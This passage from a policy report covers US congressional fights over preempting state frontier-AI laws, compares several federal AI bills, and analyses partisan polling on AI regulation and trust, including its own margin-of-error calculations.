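Federal preemption also has some Democratic support. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to fifty different sets of state rules. Some in the industry want a federal standard that also imposes duties on developers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called a ten-year preemption "too blunt," but urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and publish plans for reducing risks before release.

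The patchwork of state AI laws is smaller than its critics imply, at least for frontier models. DLA Piper counted three state laws on frontier developers, and companies with revenues above $500 million can manage three sets of rules. The harm to start-ups is a stronger argument against broad state laws than against rules that apply only to the largest firms.

Timing is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed national framework, warns of a gap if Congress overrides state laws before federal rules exist. It adds that mandatory assessments are only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. If CAISI is understaffed, even a demanding law could lead to little testing. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect and CAISI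 has the staff to apply them.

The political argument for preemption may be the hardest to dismiss. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who favours light regulation, says there will be no effective national framework unless Cantwell gets serious about preempting state laws on frontier models. If enough Republicans agree with him, advocates of oversight may have to choose between three state laws and a national one.

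### Congress after the midterm elections

The Democrats' victory in November changed the bargaining. Before the election, Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through their own bill before the new Congress met. By early December, the main new proposals were coming from Democrats, who no longer accepted the exchange.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further and targets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

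| Proposal | Sponsors | Main federal power | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards | States may set stronger rules |
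| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent who votes with Democrats), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | The ban would bind companies in every state |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the clearest case of a bill losing Republican support when it dropped preemption. The July version had three Republican sponsors. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new bill, and Hashim and colleagues identify SAFE as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Dropping preemption may not be the only reason, since Trahan also changed other parts of the bill, and Republicans who were about to lose their majority may have preferred to wait.

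Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill, which has no Republican sponsor, would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require the company to keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, the agency could forbid AI research that runs without people. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, and until then state laws would provide much of the regulation.

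The bill's sponsors describe its treatment of state law differently. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling," which would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, emphasizes clear rules for companies and room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." She presents leaving states free to act as part of a conservative case for the bill.

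Sanders and Casar have no Republican partner on their bill to ban AI "superintelligence". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Hashim and Irwin called the bill radical but said it was gaining support.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz then. The framework she published in October calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts but does not discuss preemption. She will still need Republican votes to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and preemption is the most obvious thing Republicans could ask for in return.

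### Where the divide runs

Party leaders now differ on preemption. Trump, Cruz, Guthrie and Obernolte have all worked for it, while many Democrats consider it unacceptable. Hashim and Irwin reported that Democratic leaders were annoyed with Trahan for bypassing them with the FRONTIER Act. That annoyance is a party cue, because other Democrats can see from it that they could lose their leaders' goodwill by making a deal with Republicans on preemption.

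Republicans, however, disagree enough among themselves to have defeated the president's position more than once. Commentators often describe a split between a technology wing, which wants AI companies to grow quickly without interference from states, and a populist wing, which distrusts those companies. Cruz and Greene fit this description well, but other Republicans don't. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican known for wanting a smaller federal government, called preemption a "non-starter," according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many Republican governors were protecting their states' powers, Blackburn wanted a national rulebook with the right protections, and Maloy wants federal rules that states can add to. The technology wing's opponents have been a loose alliance, and a carefully written bill might win some of them over.

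Democrats are divided too, though less so. Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sponsored a bill that would have overridden some state laws, and Klobuchar was willing to negotiate over such a bill. Most of the party has defended state authority at a time when a Republican president would appoint the federal regulators. Some Democrats may change their minds if their party wins the presidency and a Republican state challenges rules written by Democratic appointees.

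The leaders are closer on oversight itself than the fight over state laws suggests. Republicans and Democrats negotiated over a federal power to block unsafe models. In July, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Guthrie said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue." Moran has since argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if they want to win in 2028.

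The parties' leaders are dividing more over who should regulate frontier AI than over whether anyone should, but a vote could obscure that distinction. If Democrats brought a strong safety bill to the floor in 2027 that didn't preempt state laws, and nearly all Republicans voted against it for that reason, most voters would hear that Democrats had voted for AI safety and Republicans against it.

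## What Republicans and Democrats say about regulating AI

Most Democrats and most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the majority is much larger among Democrats. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which put the same question to about 1,300 adults twice in 2026. The answers below, in percent, come from the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers both surveys.

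| Group and date | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, February–March | 77 | 13 | 9 |
| Democrats, June–July | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Independents, February–March | 61 | 31 | 8 |
| Independents, June–July | 61 | 30 | 10 |
| Republicans, February–March | 53 | 38 | 7 |
| Republicans, June–July | 58 | 31 | 9 |

The figure for independents needs some care. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the first release on the spring survey, put it at 72 percent. The centre later revised its party groupings, which lowered the figure to 61 percent but left those for Democrats and Republicans unchanged. Independents who lean towards a party are counted with that party, so only about 160 people are left in the independent group.

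Majorities in both parties gave the same answer, and in the spring release the Annenberg analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. reasonably said that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." The parties still differed by 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, so a journalist could accurately report either agreement or division from the same table.

The parties disagree less about regulation than a 22-point gap suggests. In the summer, 8 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI. The gap comes almost entirely from Republicans who were satisfied with the current amount of regulation. Some may have been satisfied because their party was running the government.

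### How precise the gap is

Each percentage comes from a sample, so the gap between two of them has its own margin of error. For two separate groups, the 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said "too little," and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group.

The summer survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, but its results are less precise than those numbers suggest. Pollsters weight answers so that the sample matches the population, and counting some people more than others reduces the information the sample carries. The design effect measures this loss. Annenberg's was 1.67 for the whole sample, and dividing each party's count by that figure gives the equivalent of about 385 Democrats and 308 Republicans.

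The calculation then runs as follows:

1. For Democrats, 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 385 is about 0.00042.
2. For Republicans, 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 308 is about 0.00079.
3. The sum is about 0.00121, and its square root is about 0.035.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

The true gap in the summer was therefore probably between 15 and 29 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

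The fall from 24 to 22 points, however, is far too small to detect. The spring survey had 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for it, which gives a margin of about 7.0 points. Combining the two surveys' margins (the square root of 6.8² + 7.0²) gives a margin of nearly 10 points on the change.

That calculation treats the surveys as if different people answered each one, but 1,241 people answered both, which makes the comparison more precise. Even if this halved the margin of error, to about 5 points, a 2-point change would still be well within it. The parties may have moved slightly closer together or slightly further apart between the spring and the summer.

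The same caution applies to the claim that most Republicans want more regulation. The margin of error for Republicans alone is between 5 and 6 points, so even with the spring figure of 53 percent, the true share could have been slightly less than half. The summer figure of 58 percent is safer evidence of a majority. The 5-point rise from spring to summer is within the margin of error, as is the rise among all adults from 65 to 68 percent. The surveys could detect larger shifts, such as a 12-point rise in opposition to building data centres nearby.

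Support for regulation does seem to have grown over a longer period. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. Among Democrats, 74 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 61 percent of Republicans, a gap of 13 points.

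### Questions on which the parties agree

Some polls have found much smaller gaps. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. Eighty-three percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose protecting the public (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

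Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Respondents chose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and reducing them to develop AI as quickly as possible. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep the rules.

The gap was smaller still in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter AI rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation, and describes partisan differences as negligible. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists only 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the gap between them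 is about 8 points, so the parties could agree completely or be more than 10 points apart.

All three questions asked people to choose between two options, with no equivalent of Annenberg's "about the right amount." That difference affects the size of the partisan gap. If we exclude everyone in the summer Annenberg survey who chose the middle answer or was unsure, 91 percent of the remaining Democrats and 87 percent of the remaining Republicans said "too little." This reduces the gap between the parties from 22 points to about 4.

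People who chose Annenberg's middle answer might have divided differently if forced to choose. Still, the comparison shows how two polls could find gaps of 22 and 5 points even if underlying opinion were the same. Annenberg's question is better for finding out whether people want change, and a forced choice for finding out which direction they would prefer if change came.

The options a survey offers also affect the answers. The AI Policy Institute offered a choice between standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, and an alternative that put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people in either party would find that alternative attractive, and only 8 percent of all respondents chose it, while 78 percent chose the standards. In the same survey, 59 percent supported federal national-security testing of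 the most capable models.

Even similar questions can produce different gaps. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a gap of 22 points. When YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, the figures were 68 and 56 percent, a gap of 12. Republicans gave nearly the same answer in both polls, but Democrats differed by 8 points. Chance may explain some of this. The answer options may too, since about a tenth of YouGov's respondents did not pick any of the three speeds, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll did.

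### Questions on which they divide

Republicans and Democrats differ more when a question concerns America's place in the world. In the May Fox News poll, voters split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51 percent) or act independently (49 percent). About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act alone. That implies a gap of roughly 20 points, compared with 6 points on protecting the public in the same poll.

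The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans favoured coordinating with allies on AI standards. The word "allies" may explain much of the difference from the Fox result. The Fox question referred to "other countries", which could include China, and it also included the option of an independent course, which fits the Republican Party's "America First" slogan.

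Competition with China also affects how people answer questions about the speed of AI development. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a poll the same month, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents were split, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead.

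People seem willing to accept slower AI development in general but less willing to let another country get ahead. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say the same of limiting environmental harm.

The argument that slowing AI development might give China an advantage also comes mostly from Republicans. Trump has opposed slowing development for this reason, and Swartz (2026) notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, have made similar arguments. A survey question that mentions falling behind China may therefore act as a party cue, even if it names no politician. But Republicans who agree with the argument may also be weighing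 a real danger.

The prospect of losing to China does not always turn people against regulation. In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, described by Swartz, a majority preferred stricter rules even when told that these might mean giving up the American lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

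The Fox question made caution easier to choose because the cautious option came with no stated loss. The Change Research question did state a loss, so its result is harder to reconcile with Politico's. The two results may differ because Change Research asked about stricter regulation while Politico asked about slowing down, and some voters may believe companies can follow strict rules without losing much time. Opinion may also have changed between April and September, although concern about AI did not fall in that period.

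Naming politicians widens the gap further. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest on any of the eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people, 24 percent, who thought the two would have done about the same.

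The Harris question shows how people answer when they can use their opinion of Trump in place of an opinion on AI. The earlier questions measured views of policy, but this one measured confidence in two politicians, so it doesn't show that voters would change their minds about a rule after learning who supports it.

Many partisans will pick their own party on AI if pressed, but without much confidence, so the answers a poll offers matter here too. When Fox News asked in April which party would do better on AI, most Republicans chose their own. The AP-NORC poll let people answer "both" or "neither," and only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better equipped. Among all adults, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

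### AI compared with regulation in general

Republicans tend to be more sceptical of regulation than Democrats, so the size of the partisan gap on regulation in general is a useful baseline for AI. Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate power, asked about both in *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters. It asked whether they were more worried that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, and then asked the same question about regulating business.

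| More worried that the government will not regulate enough | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| Business in general | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

Democrats gave similar answers about regulating AI and regulating business. Most Republicans feared too little regulation of AI, but 61 percent feared too much regulation of business, so millions of Republican voters evidently make an exception for AI.

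The two questions listed their answers in different orders, with "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business. People sometimes favour the first answer they see, so the order probably exaggerates the contrast. The AI question also followed two others, on whether technology companies could be trusted with safety and whether they had too much influence over AI policy, which may have made respondents more inclined to support regulation. But the business question came immediately afterwards, so those earlier questions should have had some effect on it too, and a difference of 37 points among Republicans is too large for order alone to explain.

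Distrust of technology companies is a likely reason for the exception. In the same poll, 58 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats did not trust AI developers to give safety enough priority, and about three-quarters of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, also found that members of both parties distrusted large technology companies shortly before the election. Republicans who usually want government to leave businesses alone may see these companies as opponents.

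This exception may disappear if the parties take opposing sides. When Demand Progress asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said yes, a gap of 10 points. In a later question, it told respondents that Republicans wanted to put preemption in the annual defence bill and that Democrats opposed this. 65 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans agreed that preemption did not belong in the bill, a gap of 33 points.

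Party labels are only one possible cause of the wider gap. The later question also included arguments about national security, innovation and the proper use of a defence bill, and Democrats in the sample had already answered several questions that linked preemption to Trump. An experiment that varied only the party labels could isolate their effect.

### What sponsors and low interest do to the results

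Advocacy groups have paid for many of the polls on AI. Demand Progress opposes preemption, the AI Policy Institute wants stronger safety rules, and Navigator Research is a progressive polling project. A sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything by choosing which proposals to test, describing its own position in concrete and appealing terms, and putting the questions in an order that favors that position.

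The polls by Demand Progress and the AI Policy Institute also used opt-in web panels, whose members signed up to take surveys. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample, so it understates the uncertainty in these polls. Annenberg and AP-NORC used panels based on random selection, and Fox News drew its sample from a national voter file.

Even so, sponsorship can't explain the main finding. Fox News and Gallup had no obvious reason to exaggerate Republican support for AI rules, and their figures of 77 and 79 percent are about the same as the AI Policy Institute's 77 percent. Sponsors are more likely to have affected the exact size of the gap and the choice of subjects. A group that wants to show agreement has little reason to ask about issues the parties disagree on.

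A larger problem is that voters pay little attention to AI compared with other issues. Nearly 8 in 10 voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but people can call AI urgent without ranking it above other issues. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that likely voters in July most often named threats to democracy (28 percent), the economy (27 percent), immigration (16 percent) and health care (13 percent) as their top issue. That left 16 percent for AI and every other issue combined. Navigator Research likewise found in October that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy.

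People who haven't thought much about an issue often answer from a general feeling, so small changes in wording can change their answers a lot. Annenberg's results contain some evidence of this. Only 1 percent of respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much about AI, but in the spring, 33 percent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, even though Congress had been arguing about that for nearly a year.

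Individual answers also shifted. Among people who took both surveys, Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect) between their first and second answers about AI's expected impact on the country. Some people must have changed their views for good reasons, since AI was constantly in the news, and every survey contains some random error. Annenberg did not publish the correlation for its regulation question, but views on regulation are unlikely to be much firmer than views on AI's impact.

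Because AI oversight is a low priority for most voters, few will change their vote over it, and politicians can ignore what most of them want. The low priority also means that few people have yet tied their opinion of AI rules to their party. A party leader may find those opinions easy to change, at least among voters who hold them loosely.

### Different rules under one name

"AI regulation" covers rules on safety tests, biased hiring tools, children's chatbots, exports of computer chips and much else. Someone who wants the government to test frontier models but stop policing bias in algorithms can't accurately say whether there is too much or too little regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, even though the parties were 22 points apart on the speed of development.

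The AI Policy Institute's survey separates more of these rules than most. Its party gaps run in both directions.

| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems | 88% | 83% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
| Safety standards led by government instead of companies | 67% | 61% |
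| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Limits on exporting AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

Most of these gaps are too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size, though the 11-point gap on exports is just large enough. The pattern is still plausible, because Republicans have long been comfortable with government power on national security. If it is real, a rule requiring companies to test models for dangerous capabilities might win more Republican votes when its sponsors describe it as protection against foreign enemies than when they describe it as government control of industry.

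The first two figures may overstate support because the institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The question about the off switch also did not mention who would control it, what it would cost or when anyone could use it, so an 86 percent majority for the principle is weak evidence of support for a particular law.

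None of the measures in the table deals with bias, which caused some of the sharpest arguments in Idaho and Illinois. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) comes closer to the subject, with a March 2024 survey in which 1,756 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how important four features were when choosing an AI service. The average scores were 6.02 for accuracy, 5.65 for preventing dangerous or illegal content, 5.54 for reducing bias and 4.55 for promoting positive social values.

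Democrats tended to rate all four features higher than other respondents did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that political ideology particularly influenced Americans' views of the fourth, the promotion of social values. Reducing bias was nearly as popular as safety, which suggests the parties' voters may be less divided over it than legislators have been. But the researchers asked about the features of a product, and they described bias reduction as ensuring fairness between groups, a goal that few people would reject. A law that makes employers report the race of job applicants is more likely to divide the parties, as it did when Republicans voted against the Illinois amendment.

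Polls on "AI regulation" are therefore a poor guide to how voters would respond to a bill that combines several kinds of rules. A Republican who wants dangerous models tested but dislikes bias rules would have to decide which matters more, and party leaders could influence that decision by choosing which part of the bill to talk about.

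## How trust in AI regulators and companies shifted when the presidency changed hands

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party more skeptical that the federal government can regulate AI well. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed people in August 2024, when Biden was president, and again in February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. It asked how much confidence they had in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively and in U.S. companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the percentages who answered "not too much" or "none," from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

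| Little or no confidence in | Date | Republicans | Democrats | More sceptical party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | August 2024 | 70 | 54 | Republicans, by 16 points |
| Government to regulate AI | February 2026 | 61 | 74 | Democrats, by 13 points |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | August 2024 | 60 | 59 | Republicans, by 1 point |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | February 2026 | 53 | 65 | Democrats, by 12 points |

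The gap between Republicans and Democrats in trust in government on AI swung by 29 points between the 2024 and February surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of error for the February survey of 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, which combine to about 3.2 points on the gap. If the 2024 survey was about as precise, the margin on the swing is roughly 4.5 points, so chance can't explain the swing.

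After Trump replaced Biden, the share of Democrats who doubted the government rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans who did fell by 9. Republicans were still not very confident, and a larger share of them doubted the government under Trump than Democrats had under Biden. Among all adults, the share with doubts rose from 62 to 67 percent, entirely because more people had no confidence at all.

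Averaged across the two surveys, the figures are about 66 percent for Republicans and 64 percent for Democrats, which hides the reversal. The total for companies was 59 percent in both years because Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts in opposite directions.

People can lose confidence in a regulator and still support regulation. Most Democrats still wanted the government to do more about AI in 2026, as did most Republicans.

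### Equal worry, unequal trust

The reversal came early in Trump's term. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after his inauguration, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table because they count "some" trust as a positive answer.

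The same survey found that 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country, so they evidently did not object to government regulation itself. They may have preferred the EU's stricter AI law, or liked the EU better than the Trump administration for reasons unrelated to AI.

The parties differed on trust but were about equally worried about AI. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their figure had fallen 9 points since 2023. The Democratic figure had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Most of that rise happened while Biden was president, so the change of president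 can't explain most of it.

Democrats and Republicans may have been equally worried about AI in 2025 only because Democrats were overtaking Republicans. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 43 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. These questions differ from the one Pew asked in 2025, so the figures don't form a single trend, but Democrats were more worried in both surveys.

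Differences in experience with AI probably explain little of this. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats used chatbots. Democrats were more likely to use AI often at work, but Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that this difference was statistically insignificant after controlling for education. They also found that the parties were indistinguishable in their fear of losing a job to AI through 2025, but that a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026.

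### OpenAI and Anthropic

Views of particular companies shifted too. Each year, the Axios Harris Poll scores the reputations of 100 well-known companies. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios, and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. For comparison, The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) puts the average partisan gap for the ten highest-rated companies at 2.3 points.

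The change did not show in OpenAI's overall rank, which was 68th in 2026, the same as in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024).

Anthropic ranked 15th in 2026, with a partisan gap of only 1 point. The Washington Times (2026) notes that this was the company's first appearance in the poll, so these data can't show whether its gap had changed.

The survey method limits what these scores can show. About 325 people rated each company, and only people who said they were familiar with a company could rate it (Axios, 2026). If 140 Republicans and 140 Democrats rated OpenAI, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the gap between the parties and about 7 points for the change in that gap between two years. OpenAI's 11-point change would exceed that margin, but Anthropic's 1-point gap would be compatible with a real gap of several points in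 either direction.

Harris also changed its formula in 2026, adding a measure of relevance and dropping several others, including one for a company's values. This moved overall scores by only 0.1 points on average. But partisans may disagree about a company's values more than about its products, so the new formula could still have affected the partisan gaps.

John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right" as their innovation and market dominance came to seem unrivalled. It is unclear, though, why Republicans would admire dominance more in 2026 than in 2024. Voters may also have judged companies by their closeness to Trump, who embraced the industry but whose administration fell into a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. But Harris finished collecting ratings on 3 March 2026, too early to capture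 much of the public's reaction to that dispute. People who already knew Anthropic well enough to rate it may also have been less partisan, or more interested in technology, than most voters.

### Beliefs about whom AI helps and harms

Some of the division may have deeper causes than who is president. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. They asked about prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

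The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers, not by age, income or party. For example, if people who expect AI to destroy jobs also tend to expect it to harm consumers, the method places them together. It produced four groups. The most optimistic group thought AI would assist workers and bring lower prices and better products, while the most pessimistic expected companies to replace workers and consumers to suffer.

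People who saw a threat favoured measures to delay or stop job losses, which could include heavy regulation or bans on some kinds of automation. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for instance through retraining. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

This lets parties appeal to voters' existing beliefs about AI as well as their loyalty. A politician who promises to protect jobs from AI would appeal to people who already believe that AI threatens jobs, many of whom may already support the politician's party. The division can also exist without Trump, since the survey included Canadians.

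But the survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether people who fear for workers choose a party that shares their fear or learn the fear from their party. Beliefs about jobs are also only a partial guide to views on oversight. Someone who expects AI to lower prices might still want the government to test the most capable models.

### Loyalty, policy or distrust of the other side's government

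Party loyalty could explain the reversal in Pew's figures if voters took their view of AI regulators from their party's leaders. Voters could also have been responding reasonably to a change in policy. Or they may distrust almost anything the government does when the other party runs it, whether or not it involves AI.

Policy is a good explanation for Democrats' loss of confidence. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office. After preemption failed in Congress, he asked for a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies, as Toscano and Stone note in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both moves were setbacks for Democrats who wanted stricter rules.

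This explanation fits Republicans less well. Most of them also thought the government was doing too little about AI, yet fewer lacked confidence in it than in 2024. Some may have meant something different by "effective" regulation. A Republican who had feared that Biden's officials would police bias or hold back American companies could reasonably have felt relieved when they left. That may account for the 9-point change, but it is hard to know without asking people what they expect a regulator to do.

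General distrust explains both parties' shifts, and it was visible well before the fight over preemption. Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* tracks the share of people who trust Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. Among liberal Democrats, that share fell from 33 percent in May 2024 to 14 percent in February 2025, weeks after the inauguration, and to 5 percent by September. Among conservative Republicans, it rose from 7 to 19 and then to 26 percent over the same period. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) describes higher trust in the president's party as a familiar pattern, documented since the 1960s.

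The pattern also appears outside the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) examined surveys from 25 countries and found that in most of them, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Trust in a country or institution to regulate AI also closely matched people's general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view.

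Trust also differed by ideology. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent on the left. In the United States, 56 percent of conservatives and 31 percent of liberals did. Few Australians are likely to feel loyalty to the Republican Party, so many probably judged American AI regulation by their opinion of the government in charge of it.

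General distrust doesn't easily explain the size of the changes, though. Gallup found that trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points among Republicans after Trump took office, fell by 78 among Democrats and rose by 3 among independents, according to Semafor, a news site. If people had simply transferred these feelings to AI, the Republican change in Pew's AI survey should have been far larger than 9 points. Most Republicans trusted Trump's government but still doubted that it could regulate AI. Their doubts may reflect a low opinion of the government's technical competence, which a new president would do little to change.

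It also doesn't directly explain why confidence in companies split by party, since companies are not part of the government. Democrats might have come to see AI companies as Trump's allies, or as firms the government no longer restrained. The second view would be a sensible response to policy, because companies with fewer rules have more freedom to behave badly.

General distrust probably explains much of the change in confidence in government, and policy probably explains some of the change among Democrats. The evidence that people were following a party line on AI is weaker. Party loyalty would be consistent with what happened to OpenAI's reputation, but none of these surveys separates it from the other explanations.

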